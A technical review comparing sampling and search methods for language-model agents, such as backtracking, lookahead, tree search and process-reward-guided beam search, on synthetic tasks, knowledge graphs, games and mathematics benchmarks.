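The bias toward *a* does not reduce the reward, but a score that lags by one symbol can. For example, suppose the reward is the share of ones in a binary string, and the target distribution makes each symbol 1 with probability 0.73. The scorer gives each partial string the value it had before its last symbol was added. Each score is within a factor of two of the true value, but 0 and 1 always get the same score as candidates for the next symbol, so the sampler picks between them at random. Over 400 symbols, it writes about 200 ones instead of 292, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the length.

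Something similar could happen in the date repair if a scorer detected a bad edit only after the next test run. By then, an agent that only moves forward couldn't undo the edit.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let the sampler erase. Their algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), treats generation as a random walk on the tree of partial strings. At each move, it can add a step or delete the latest one, with these weights:

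- adding a particular step: π(step) × the score of the longer string
- deleting the latest step: the score of the current string.

It picks among these moves in proportion to their weights. In the late-score example, this deletes a 0 about 65% of the time and a 1 about 41% of the time, so the late score now favours ones.

Each link in the tree joins a partial string to the same string with one more step. Its weight, up to a common factor at each end, is the base policy's probability of the longer string times that string's score. In the long run, the walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished string has only one link, so how often the walk visits it depends on its own final score. If the final scores are exact, the finished strings appear in exactly the target proportions, and errors in the earlier scores affect only how long the walk takes to settle.

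The main theorem puts an upper limit on that time. It assumes that the final reward is exact and every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. For a string of H steps, the walk then needs on the order of H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves, ignoring logarithms, to get close to the target distribution. It may be in the middle of a string at that point and have to start again, up to about H times, for a total of order H³. A known modification reduces this to order H², which Rohatgi and colleagues think may be the best that algorithms of this type can do. Sampling without deletion takes H steps. For a string of 400 steps, that is 400 steps without deletion and 160,000 with it, ignoring constant factors.

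A limit on the error of every score is a strong assumption, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee one. A second theorem requires only that the scores be accurate on average, and it doesn't require an exact final reward. Its guarantee is weaker. VGB will give most of the target's typical outputs a probability not too far below the correct one, and the bound on the number of moves grows as H⁵. The average is taken over the target distribution, not over the base policy's trajectories. This matters because the scorer in the secret-sequence example is accurate on average for the base policy but useless for the target. Whether standard training can meet the theorem's accuracy condition is an open question.

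VGB's guarantee also applies only where the search can return to earlier states, which is easy with text but often not with terminal commands.

### Brackets, test cases and a missing letter

In the experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop VGB as soon as it completes a string, which saves time but may bias the results. VGB still outperformed value-weighted sampling with trained scorers. On the a, b, c task, it came closer to the target distribution at lengths from 5 to 10, with larger gains on longer strings.

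In another synthetic task, ordinary training produces a late score. Strings consist of blocks of four or five symbols. The last symbol in each block shows whether the earlier ones contained an odd or even number of ones, and it has to be 0. The second-to-last symbol settles the parity, but to catch an error there the scorer must learn to compute the parity itself, which is notoriously hard for neural networks. For much of training, the scorer detects a bad block only once it is complete. A sampler that can't delete then gets each block right half the time, so it completes ten blocks about once in a thousand attempts. VGB found correct strings in less actual running time, and its lead grew with length. In this task, the scoring errors affected success as well as the distribution.

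The bracket experiment is closer to the usual setting. The researchers trained a small language model on balanced strings of round and square brackets, mostly square, then gave it an opening made up entirely of round ones. The model completed this unfamiliar opening correctly only 2.8% of the time. They trained a scorer on 10,000 of its completions and drew 3,000 samples with each method:

| Method | Average steps | Correct | Distinct correct strings |
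|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Value-weighted sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Step-level selection, 8 candidates | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Step-level selection, 32 candidates | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Step-level selection with eight candidates was the most accurate method and used about a third as many steps as plain VGB, but its correct answers included only 18 different strings. VGB was nearly as accurate and found 137 different strings. With 32 candidates, step-level selection produced the same correct string over and over, and its accuracy fell. The momentum version of VGB, which is less likely to switch between adding and deleting, needed far fewer steps.

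The step counts somewhat understate VGB's computation, because each of its moves also scores all eight symbols that could come next. When a program can check the finished string, as it easily can with brackets, a simpler alternative is to make several independent attempts by value-weighted sampling. Three attempts would include a correct string 93% of the time, which matches VGB with 51 steps instead of 393. The case for backtracking is therefore weak when only one correct string of this length is needed, but it should be stronger for longer strings, where independent attempts succeed less often.

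VGB's advantage in reproducing the target distribution was more consistent. The researchers tested twelve unfamiliar prefixes, this time with an exact check at the end, and measured where the opening brackets fell in the completions. VGB was closer to the target than value-weighted sampling on all twelve. On ten of them, it also needed fewer steps than sampling complete strings from the base model until one was correct. The momentum version of VGB lost most of the advantage in reproducing the target distribution.

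The bracket results also suggest why deletion works before the end of a string. On one opening, value-weighted sampling often made its fatal mistake at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of 17 positions, and the average score fell quickly afterward, well before the string was complete.

The gains on code were smaller. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, had to write valid test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Among valid test cases, VGB's error in the distribution of list lengths was 24% lower than that of value-weighted sampling. The two methods were about equal in the types of objects used and the share of distinct test cases. VGB was also more accurate in a separate check, but not when the scorer used the model's internal state at only the latest token instead of an average over the whole output. So the benefit of backtracking depends on whether the scorer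 can still detect earlier mistakes.

The last experiment used no trained scorer. The same model had to write a sentence without the letter "e", and the score checked mainly whether the text so far contained one, so it measured almost nothing but step correctness. A sampler that only moves forward can pass this check at every token and still produce strange text. In one sentence it wrote, a character named Vicky buys "two hamburgars".

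VGB multiplied the check by a factor α for each token still to come. This has no effect on a forward-only sampler, but it changes how often VGB deletes. With α at 0.3, VGB deletes the latest token 25% of the time if words without an "e" have 90% of the base model's probability for the next token, and 91% of the time if they have only 3%. So it tends to back out of phrases with no natural continuation without an "e", even though the check doesn't assess what comes next. The language model GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent across a range of values for α.

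### Other ways to limit the damage

Backtracking can save exponentially many steps in some environments. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) describe a chain of n states in which each attempted step has an even chance of moving forward or falling into a dead end. For a chain of 20, a run without backtracking succeeds about once in a million times. An agent that can recognise the dead end and return to the previous state needs 40 steps on average. They prove that if an algorithm knows the expected number of steps remaining from every state under the best strategy, it never needs to undo more than its latest step.

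Errors in that knowledge can remove the benefit. Azarmehr and colleagues show that the algorithm can tolerate random noise if it can get fresh estimates, because the noise averages out. But if an adversary can shift every estimate by a small fixed percentage, no efficient algorithm exists in general. VGB's theorem allows fixed percentage errors in a different quantity, the base policy's chance of success. In the 20-step chain, one step forward doubles that chance, so the change is still visible despite a 10% error. The same step reduces the expected number of remaining steps from 40 to 38, a 5% change that a 10% error can easily hide.

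Undoing only the latest step can also be slow if the mistake came early. To fix the third symbol of a hundred, VGB has to delete 97 others first. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts the method to models that can fill in text in any order, so it can erase a symbol at any position.

A search can also keep several partial solutions and repeatedly copy the promising ones, instead of backtracking. In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse sequential Monte Carlo, which chooses what to copy by random draws weighted by the scores. Unlike VGB, it can extend all its partial solutions in parallel. They prove that it approaches the target distribution if it keeps enough partial solutions. In their bound, the number that suffices grows as H².

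They also prove a lower bound for every myopic method of this kind, meaning one that decides what to keep at each step without using scores from later steps. Even if every score is within a constant factor of the truth, the number of partial solutions must grow with length, at a rate of at least log H / log log H. With perfect scores, one is enough. Some dependence on length is therefore unavoidable without lookahead, but the bound grows so slowly that it is a weak constraint at practical lengths. For a million steps, the formula in the theorem gives a value of about 1.3.

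The size of the scoring error predicted accuracy poorly on mathematics problems. Golowich and colleagues adjusted how sharply a PRM's scores separated good partial solutions from bad ones, then ran sequential Monte Carlo on ten problems. Scores that matched the target distribution less well often led to more correct answers. They suspect that sharper scores removed more wrong solutions, along with some right ones. Losing right solutions counts as an error when the goal is to reproduce a distribution, but only one correct solution has to survive to solve a mathematics problem.

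## Controlled experiments on graphs with a known right path

The proofs show that a local score can lead an agent badly astray, but not how often a language model's own scores do so. Wang and colleagues tested this on knowledge graphs, which store facts as named links between entities. Their agent received a question and a starting entity and had to follow links to the answer. The researchers had the full graph, so they could check after any step whether the agent could still reach the answer.

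### From a novel to a city

Suppose the question asks which city the author of a certain novel taught in. Starting at the novel, the agent can follow "written by" to the author, "taught at" to a university, and "located in" to the right city. But the novel also has a "setting" link that goes straight to a city. A scorer that judges each link by how relevant it looks may well prefer the "setting" link.

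The real questions came from three standard sets. Most WebQSP questions need one or two links, CWQ questions typically need two to four, and GrailQA has more complex combinations. For each question, Wang and colleagues supplied a part of the graph that was certain to contain a route to the answer, so missing information couldn't explain a failure. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and kept the model, the agent program and the step score fixed while they changed the search:

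- Greedy selection took the link with the highest score.
- Beam search kept the eight partial routes with the highest total scores and took the next step of the best one.
- Lookahead added each link's score to the score of the best link after it, then took the link with the highest total.

Lookahead therefore used the same myopic score as greedy selection, but applied it one link further ahead. That can be enough to find the right path. In the example, none of the links from the novel's setting has much to do with teaching, while the author has a link called "taught at".

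On both CWQ and WebQSP, greedy selection lost accuracy quickly as the required path grew longer. Beam search helped a little, but the benefit didn't last on longer paths. Lookahead also lost accuracy, but more slowly. Over whole question sets, the differences were smaller than these trends might suggest. With an agent program called Think-on-Graph, Llama 3.1 8B answered these percentages correctly:

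| Search | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 46.9 | 73.8 | 71.7 |
| Beam search | 51.3 | 77.1 | 75.4 |
| Lookahead | 52.7 | 77.9 | 74.6 |

Here lookahead was hardly better than beam search. On GrailQA it was slightly worse, as it was with the three other models tested in the same program. In a second program, Plan-on-Graph, which breaks the question into parts, lookahead beat beam search with every model on every question set. Changing the program could matter more than changing the search method. Moving from Think-on-Graph to Plan-on-Graph raised Llama's accuracy on CWQ with greedy search from 46.9% to 65.8%, a larger gain than any search method achieved within Think-on-Graph.

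### Traps at the first step

To study early mistakes directly, Wang and colleagues looked for what they call myopic traps. They listed every possible first step for a question and marked a step as a trap if it was among those with the highest local scores but was much worse than another step that led to the answer. A step counted as much worse if the answer could no longer be reached from it or if the remaining route was much longer. "Setting" would be such a trap if no route led from that city to the right one.

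They then measured how often each method took a trap at the first step, at which step it first left every shortest route, and how often it still reached the answer after that first error. The table shows averages over the three question sets and includes FLARE, their own planning method.

| Measure | Greedy selection | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
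| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Recovers after first error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search fell into more traps than greedy selection, so in this respect searching more widely made the myopia worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to summing local scores, which favours routes that look relevant at every link, regardless of where they lead.

These rates can't apply to all the questions. On WebQSP, greedy selection took a trap 51.8% of the time and recovered from 6.1% of its first errors. If those rates held for every question, its accuracy could be at most 51%, but it was 73.8%. By the same calculation, beam search could reach at most 39%, but it reached 77.1%. The rates probably come from a harder subset of questions in which a trap existed, and Wang and colleagues don't report its size. They are good evidence of what each method does when it meets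 a trap, but not of how common traps are.

FLARE's average first error on WebQSP came at step 3.2, although most of those questions need only one or two links. The average error positions are therefore more useful for ranking the methods than for showing where errors occur.

### Forcing the first step

A method that avoids traps might do better for some unrelated reason, so Wang and colleagues also fixed the first step themselves. The search methods performed alike when the first step was correct, and all of them failed when it was a trap. They conclude that early myopic commitment is the main source of long-horizon failure under step-wise selection.

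This is the strongest causal evidence in the study, because it changes one decision and leaves the rest of the method alone. However, the study reports it in only one sentence, without numbers. The two results are also not equally informative. If a trap cuts off the answer, any search that takes it fails by definition. Failure is informative only for the milder traps, which leave a longer route to the answer open.

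The result for the correct first step is more interesting, but the short paths limit how far it generalises. A myopic score works well at the last link, where the most relevant-looking step is usually the answer. On a two-link question, only the first step therefore needs foresight, and forcing the correct one removes the whole difficulty. In a repair that takes forty commands, an agent may face a dozen such choices, and getting the first one right would not make a greedy agent as good as one that looks ahead.

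### Simulate, pass back, commit to one step

FLARE, short for Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Before each real step, it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes up to eight links from the current entity.
2. The method simulates 16 walks of up to three links, using the usual rule for such searches.
3. A language model compares the simulated walks and scores each as a whole. If a new walk closely resembles an earlier one, the method reuses the old score.
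4. Each score passes back to every link on its walk, and a link's value is the average over all walks that used it.
5. The agent takes the first link with the highest value, discards the rest of the plan and starts again from the new entity.

From the novel, one simulated walk goes through the author and the university and ends in the right city. Its high score raises the estimated value of "written by" before the agent has moved. Because the agent takes only one real step at a time, later simulations can correct a bad estimate, though they can't undo the step already taken.

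Averaged over four models and both agent programs, FLARE answered 71.8% of CWQ questions correctly, against 66.5% for lookahead, 63.3% for beam search and 59.8% for greedy selection. Its lead over greedy selection was about the same on the other two sets: 11.7 points on WebQSP and 11.3 on GrailQA. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE also beat the much more capable GPT-4o with greedy selection in five of six comparisons, and was 0.1 points behind in the sixth.

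FLARE used about 21,000 tokens per question. Without the limit on proposed links, it needed 61,000 to reach the same accuracy, and without the store of earlier scores, it needed 34,000. Beam search and lookahead improved at first with larger budgets but levelled off well below FLARE.

The comparison with FLARE is less controlled than the one between greedy selection and lookahead. FLARE searches further and more often, but it also replaces the sum of step scores with a model's judgement of whole walks, so some of its gain may come from better scoring. In many of these questions, three links cover most or all of the route, so the method can often reach the answer in its search before it commits to a step. It couldn't do that early in a long software repair.

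Wang and colleagues also sorted 50 failures by hand for each method and question set. Under greedy selection and beam search, most failures came from an early step that looked good but ruined the route. FLARE had fewer failures of this kind, and a larger share of its failures were loops or premature stops.

The advantage carried over to ALFWorld, a text-based household game in which some plausible actions make the goal unreachable. On 200 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a standard agent succeeded on 61.3%, compared with 66.7% with beam search and 77.8% with FLARE. A tree search that committed to its whole plan reached 73.5%, so replanning may have helped, but the difference is only about nine tasks. A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting reached 77.4% without a search tree, less than one task behind FLARE, so an agent can apparently learn much of the same foresight in training.

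### The missing comparison

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't cover chance events, hidden information or environments that an agent must learn about as it goes. In those experiments, the agent could simulate any link exactly and get a score for the result. An agent at a terminal often can do neither, and it may be unable to undo a command. The quality of the scores matters too. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) reports that tree search works well when an oracle judges the candidate plans, but that most open models of the time were mediocre judges.

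A more important gap for the question of myopic selection is that no version of the agent chose steps greedily using a score trained to predict whether the agent would reach the answer. The experiment shows that greedy selection fails with a relevance score, but it can't show whether the failure comes from choosing one step at a time or from the score.

Chess provides something close to that missing comparison. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a network learned to predict the value that the chess engine Stockfish assigns to each legal move, then played the move with the highest prediction. With no search during play, it reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster strength. Many chess moves win a piece now and lose the game later, so this result shows that greedy selection can handle traps when the score accounts for them. The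 network learned that foresight from Stockfish, which does search.

Search can still improve play when the value estimates are already good. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) combined Monte Carlo tree search with a language model that had learned to value positions. Even a fairly small search budget added about 300 Elo points, enough to turn an even match into an expected score of 85%.

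Looking further ahead does not always help, however. In *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026), adding lookahead to greedy filling of the grid raised a model's solve rate on 1,000 logic-grid puzzles from 80.9% to 85.6%. On a harder set, the solve rate was 90.4% with three steps of lookahead, 89.6% with four, and lower still with five. Game researchers have known since the 1980s that deeper search can make decisions worse. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), earlier work found this effect strongest where each position offers many moves, neighbouring positions differ greatly in value, and the score takes only a few distinct values. The effect is uncommon in real games, but a coarse score from a language model meets at least the last condition.

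### Lookahead that the model writes but does not use

Wang and colleagues treat a language model's step-by-step reasoning as greedy selection. This is an assumption, since a model might consider later moves in its reasoning and choose accordingly. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in four-in-a-row, a two-player game with fully known rules, played on a 4-by-9 board.

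The researchers ran a tournament among 27 models and collected 9,696 complete reasoning traces from the 14 models that exposed them. GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree of the moves and replies that the model had considered. The researchers then tried to predict the move the model played. One predictor scored the positions at the ends of the branches and passed the scores back up the tree, assuming best play by both sides. A myopic predictor scored only the position right after each candidate move.

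The myopic predictor was more accurate for every model in the analysis. On turns where only one of the two predictors was right, the myopic one was right 1,236 times and the full-tree one 512 times. Chen and colleagues also removed selected paragraphs from the reasoning, and the results again indicated that the choice of move depended mainly on the shallow part. Considering more first moves predicted a higher win rate, but looking deeper did not once the researchers controlled for the number of first moves. Among people playing the same game, by contrast, stronger players search deeper.

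The predictors score positions with a few simple features, such as unblocked pairs and threes, so part of the full tree's disadvantage could come from poor scores at its ends. Still, the result and the test on edited reasoning together support the assumption about greedy reasoning. The result also suggests why FLARE passes results back by a fixed rule, because only writing down possible futures may not change a model's choice.

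### Puzzles with silent dead ends

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 114 levels of six puzzle games, which the agents played through screenshots, clicks and drags. In two of the games, a legal move can make the level unsolvable by using up a free hole or storage space that a later move needs. The game gives no warning when this happens, but the researchers can identify such positions by exhaustive search.

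The strongest agent, GPT-6-Astra, completed 91.7% of its objectives, most of which were chains of several levels. Seven of the ten general-purpose agents completed no objectives above medium difficulty. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their interventions that agents judge a move by its visible progress and neglect the options it leaves open. This is close to the diagnosis from the knowledge graphs.

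In the puzzles, unlike the graph experiments, a trap needn't decide the final result if the player can recognise it and restart. In the game Bolt Unscrew, a human player reached a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts at a level, a higher rate than the agents' 173 of 439, yet went on to solve every objective. The comparison is rough, because the human also played harder levels that many agents never reached. The agents mostly mistook rejected moves for missed clicks. When the researchers told them that the board was lost, they restarted, but most then reached another dead end, even with a record of the failed attempt.

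## Mathematics benchmarks of step selection and whole-solution selection

Experiments on mathematics benchmarks have tested agents that choose steps greedily by a score trained to predict the final result, which the knowledge-graph experiments did not. Several groups have trained PRMs for mathematics. The answers are easy to check, and a search can copy a partial solution freely because it is only text. Researchers can also compare step selection and whole-solution selection more fairly by generating the same amount of text for each.

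### The same budget for every method

Snell and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2024 on 500 MATH questions, with a version of PaLM 2 as the base policy. Their PRM estimated the base policy's chance of reaching the right answer, so it was far less myopic than a relevance score.

Snell and colleagues measured every budget in complete solutions. With a budget of 64, best-of-N writes 64 solutions. In one setting, beam search keeps 16 partial solutions, writes four possible next steps for each and keeps the best 16 of the resulting 64, so it writes about as many steps overall as best-of-N. They also counted the steps that lookahead search simulates, so N candidates with k simulated steps each use N × (k + 1) of the budget. With k = 3, a budget of 64 allows only 16 candidates at a time. Every method ended with a vote among its finished solutions, in which each answer's total was the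 sum of the scores of the solutions that reached it.

Beam search did best with small budgets, but its lead shrank and often reversed as budgets grew. A simple example shows how step selection can produce a lead at small budgets. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each step is correct 70% of the time, and no mistake is recoverable. A complete attempt then succeeds 2.8% of the time, and 16 attempts include a correct one 37% of the time. A perfect scorer choosing among four candidates at every step would succeed 92% of the time, while generating only as many steps as four complete attempts.

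Real scorers make mistakes, and how much those mistakes mattered depended on how hard the question was. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often the base policy solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. On the hardest group, no method made much progress.

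The likely reason is that the base policy already solves most easy questions, so a search has few errors to remove, and further selection mostly favours whatever the PRM overrates. Some selected solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others had only one or two steps. On harder questions, complete correct attempts are rare, but a search can build on a good beginning when it finds one.

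Choosing the method and its settings by question difficulty nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter as many solutions, for example 16 instead of 64. This comparison excludes the compute needed to estimate difficulty, for which Snell and colleagues used 2,048 attempts per question.

Lookahead generally did worst at a given budget, although it had helped on the knowledge graphs. The scores there didn't reflect later links, so looking one link ahead gave the agent information it lacked. Here the PRM already estimated the final result, and simulating three more steps could make that estimate somewhat more accurate but used three quarters of the budget. Snell and colleagues also suspect that lookahead exploited the PRM's errors the most because it was the strongest search. Their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

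### The policy, the scorer and the difficulty

These results come from one base policy and one PRM, so it's unclear how general they are. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested base policies with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and PRMs with 1.5 to 72 billion. They used MATH-500, which has 500 questions from MATH, and the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. They tried best-of-N, beam search, and a diverse beam search that divides the beam into groups and selects candidates within each group separately.

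They also defined difficulty differently. The largest model solved 76% of the MATH-500 questions in more than 80% of its attempts, so even the harder of five equal groups would contain questions that it found easy. Liu and colleagues therefore called a question easy if the base policy solved it at least half the time, hard if it succeeded less than 10% of the time, and medium in between. The best method on MATH-500 varied as follows:

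| Size of base policy | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 billion | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7 to 32 billion | Diverse beam search | Diverse beam search | Beam search |
| 72 billion | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

The first row is consistent with the earlier results on PaLM 2. Liu and colleagues explain the last row by saying that a strong model doesn't need a verifier to choose its steps.

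The choice of PRM mattered as much as the choice of policy. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base policy, search improved markedly with larger budgets when it used PRMs from the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math series. With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, search did worse than a majority vote among complete solutions, and best-of-N was usually the better choice. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the solutions a PRM was trained on and those it scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because none of these PRMs was trained on Llama 3.1's solutions, yet the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs worked well. PRMs that were more accurate on individual steps in a separate test also gave better final results, so accuracy probably explains part of the difference.

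The choice of scorer can change how many tokens a search generates at the same nominal budget. With the same base policy, search with one RLHFlow PRM generated nearly twice as many tokens as search with the other. The first PRM was trained on longer solutions and may therefore score them higher.

With the best method for each case, Llama 3.2 1B rose from 26.0% to 66.2% on MATH-500, and Qwen2.5 72B rose from 83.8% to 91.8%. The comparison in the paper's title is less even than it sounds, because the small Llama model reached 72.2% with a budget of 512 solutions, while the 405-billion-parameter model reached 71.4% with a single answer. On AIME, the small model was well behind the larger one.

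### Twenty-three problem sets

Cinquin and colleagues tested fewer models on far more problems. They ran one base policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with the PRM from the same series on 23 problem sets ranging from school exercises to AIME. Their best-of-8 picked the complete solution whose last step scored highest. The table gives each method's mean accuracy over the 23 sets, a p-value for its difference from best-of-8, and the number of tokens it generated relative to best-of-8.

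| Method | Mean accuracy | p-value | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | – | 1.0 |
| Beam search, summed scores | 71.9% | 0.189 | 2.6 |
| Greedy selection, 6 candidates | 71.6% | 0.043 | 0.7 |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| Greedy selection, 20 candidates | 71.2% | 0.039 | 2.3 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 0.987 | 10.9 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | below 0.001 | 8.0 |

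Greedy selection with 20 candidates and tree search both average 71.2%, but their p-values against best-of-8 are very different because of how the Wilcoxon signed-rank test works. The test ranks the per-set differences between two methods by size and checks whether one method has most of the rank total, so a huge loss on one set counts for little more than a large one. Greedy selection trailed best-of-8 by small amounts on 17 of the 23 sets. Most of the points tree search lost to best-of-8 were on one set, MMLU-STEM, where it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, tree search would average 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%.

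A p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence when a study compares 15 methods with the winner. Comparing the methods' ranks on each set gives clearer evidence against greedy selection, with p-values of 0.003 for 6 candidates and 0.009 for 20. The tests showed no reliable difference between best-of-8 and either beam search or tree search, but this doesn't show that the methods are equal. The two 30-question AIME sets count as much in these averages as sets many times their size.

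Cinquin and colleagues conclude that tree search brings no significant improvement despite using more computation. This holds for beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, but greedy selection with six candidates generated about a third fewer tokens than best-of-8 and scored only 1.1 points lower. Best-of-5 or best-of-6 would have been a fairer comparison for greedy selection, since either would have generated a similar number of tokens.

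The study also has no run without selection, so it can't directly show whether choosing steps improved on the base policy. A rough comparison suggests it did. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 79.8% with single answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 questions from MATH. In this study, greedy selection with six candidates scored 86.0% on MATH.

Greedy best-first search failed because it reached a final answer only 53% of the time, compared with about 98% for most of the other methods. It always extends the partial solution with the highest score, wherever that is in the tree. Shorter partial solutions have fewer steps that could be wrong, so the search probably kept returning to early steps.

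### What a falling correlation means

At least one of the eight complete solutions was correct on 79.8% of questions. Selecting a correct solution whenever one existed would have beaten the majority vote by 8.4 points, but selecting with the PRM beat it by only 1.3. The base policy therefore generated many correct solutions that the PRM did not select.

Step selection uses the PRM's scores far more often than best-of-8 does, and at points where they may be less accurate. Cinquin and colleagues found that the correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They conclude that the PRM estimates value poorly and gets worse further from the answer.

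The decline alone is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because even exact success probabilities correlate less with final correctness at early steps, when the outcome is still uncertain. Suppose half of all first steps lead to success 40% of the time and the other half 80%. Exact scores of 0.4 and 0.8 would have a correlation of only 0.41 with final correctness. The average solution also had fewer than ten steps, so the figure of 0.37 comes from unusually long solutions, which may belong to harder problems.

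The correlation of 0.5 near the end is more informative, because the answer is almost settled by then and an accurate scorer's correlation would be close to 1. Other results also suggest that the step scores are inaccurate. Raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 didn't help greedy selection, and neither did a method that kept sampling steps until a higher score seemed unlikely to be worth the extra computation. The tree search that used only the scores of finished solutions had the best average rank of all the tree methods. Scores were also more reliable on GSM8K and MATH, the two sets the PRM was trained on.

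Scoring errors are more dangerous when the base policy is weak, as Joo and Klabjan (2026) show in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They treat the PRM's score as the true value plus bias and random noise. If there is no bias and a typical error is as large as a promising step's true advantage over a dead end, a dead end gets the highest score 7% of the time when three of four candidates are promising, and 45% of the time when only one is. Choosing at random would pick a dead end 25% and 75% of the time, so selecting by score helps in both cases, and it helps the weaker policy more. This fits the finding that small models gain most from search, even though their searches go wrong more often.

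In their experiments with two small models and matched budgets of 16 and 64 solutions, PRM-guided beam search beat best-of-N in five of 16 comparisons, lost nine and tied two. If a PRM overrates one idea, an ordinary beam fills up with near-copies of it. They therefore changed the selection rule to penalize keeping partial solutions that resemble one another, measuring similarity with the PRM's internal representations. With this rule, beam search beat best-of-N in 11 of the 16 comparisons and tied the other five.

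Joo and Klabjan report average relative improvements of 17 to 35% over ordinary beam search. Low scores on AIME inflate these averages, because one or two extra correct answers can nearly double a score there. On MATH-500, the gains were between 0.6 and 4.4 percentage points.

### Scorers that make step selection work

Whether a search improves accuracy can depend on the scorer alone. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compares two scores in the same beam search on 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. One is the Math-Shepherd PRM's score for the latest step, and the other is the model's own confidence in its text. With a beam of four, the PRM score raised the accuracy of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points over a single sample. Using the model's confidence instead left one model's accuracy unchanged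 and lowered the others' by 3.9 and 5.4 points.

Dalal and colleagues describe the Math-Shepherd score as the probability that a step is correct, but its training labels came from rollouts, so it is closer to an estimate of value. The gains therefore don't show that a myopic score improves finished solutions. Because the baseline was a single sample, the gains also don't show that beam search was the best use of the extra computation.

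A model's probabilities can be useful if they come from a stronger model. *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026) describes a method that picks the passage to which a large model assigns a higher probability than the small model that wrote it does. The method uses no reward model, yet on most benchmarks it matched or beat search guided by a 72-billion-parameter PRM. It came within 0.4 points of having the large model write the answer, so its appeal depends on whether scoring takes less compute than writing.

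Another way to improve a scorer is to have it reason before it judges. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) started from open reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. Used as judges without further training, these models often got stuck in loops, reached the length limit or tried to solve the problem themselves. The researchers had one such model check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 checks that agreed with the human label on every step. Training on those checks produced ThinkPRM, which writes an argument about each step and then marks it correct or incorrect.

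The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, guided beam search by Llama 3.2 3B. It was about 5 points more accurate than a conventional PRM built on the same model and trained on about 90 times as many step labels, the whole of PRM800K. With 16 beams, it beat the best ready-made PRM tested by more than 7 points. Averaging four independent checks of each solution added more than 5 points. The test had only 100 questions, so each point is one question.

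This is good evidence that a more careful judge of correctness makes step selection better. It doesn't show that step selection beats whole-solution selection, because the beam-search test compared scorers, not search methods. A reasoning scorer uses more compute, since each check typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Khalifa and colleagues add that the scorer's outputs cluster near 0 and 1, and that it tends to reject later steps after rejecting an earlier one.

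Setlur and colleagues' score for progress, by contrast, did give beam search a clear lead over best-of-N.

### Reasoning models as the base policy

Most of these base policies write solutions of about ten steps. Reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens and often correct themselves, so a bad step is less likely to ruin the solution and an early score is based on less evidence. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a beam search called Gambit in *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning*, using three open reasoning models from 2025 with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

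Gambit works on 256 solutions at once. A small network reads the model's internal state at the end of each paragraph and scores it, and a solution's score is the average of its paragraph scores so far. At regular intervals, the search drops the 16 lowest-scoring solutions and starts 16 new branches from the highest-scoring ones. A solution can't branch until it is 12,000 tokens long, because early scores are too noisy. Gambit therefore uses step scores much more sparingly than a method that chooses every step with them.

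On one hard AIME question, which Yang and colleagues chose as an example, the base policy succeeded in 6.2% of its attempts. They paused 64 attempts partway and continued the highest-scoring one 64 times, and 87.5% of the continuations were right.

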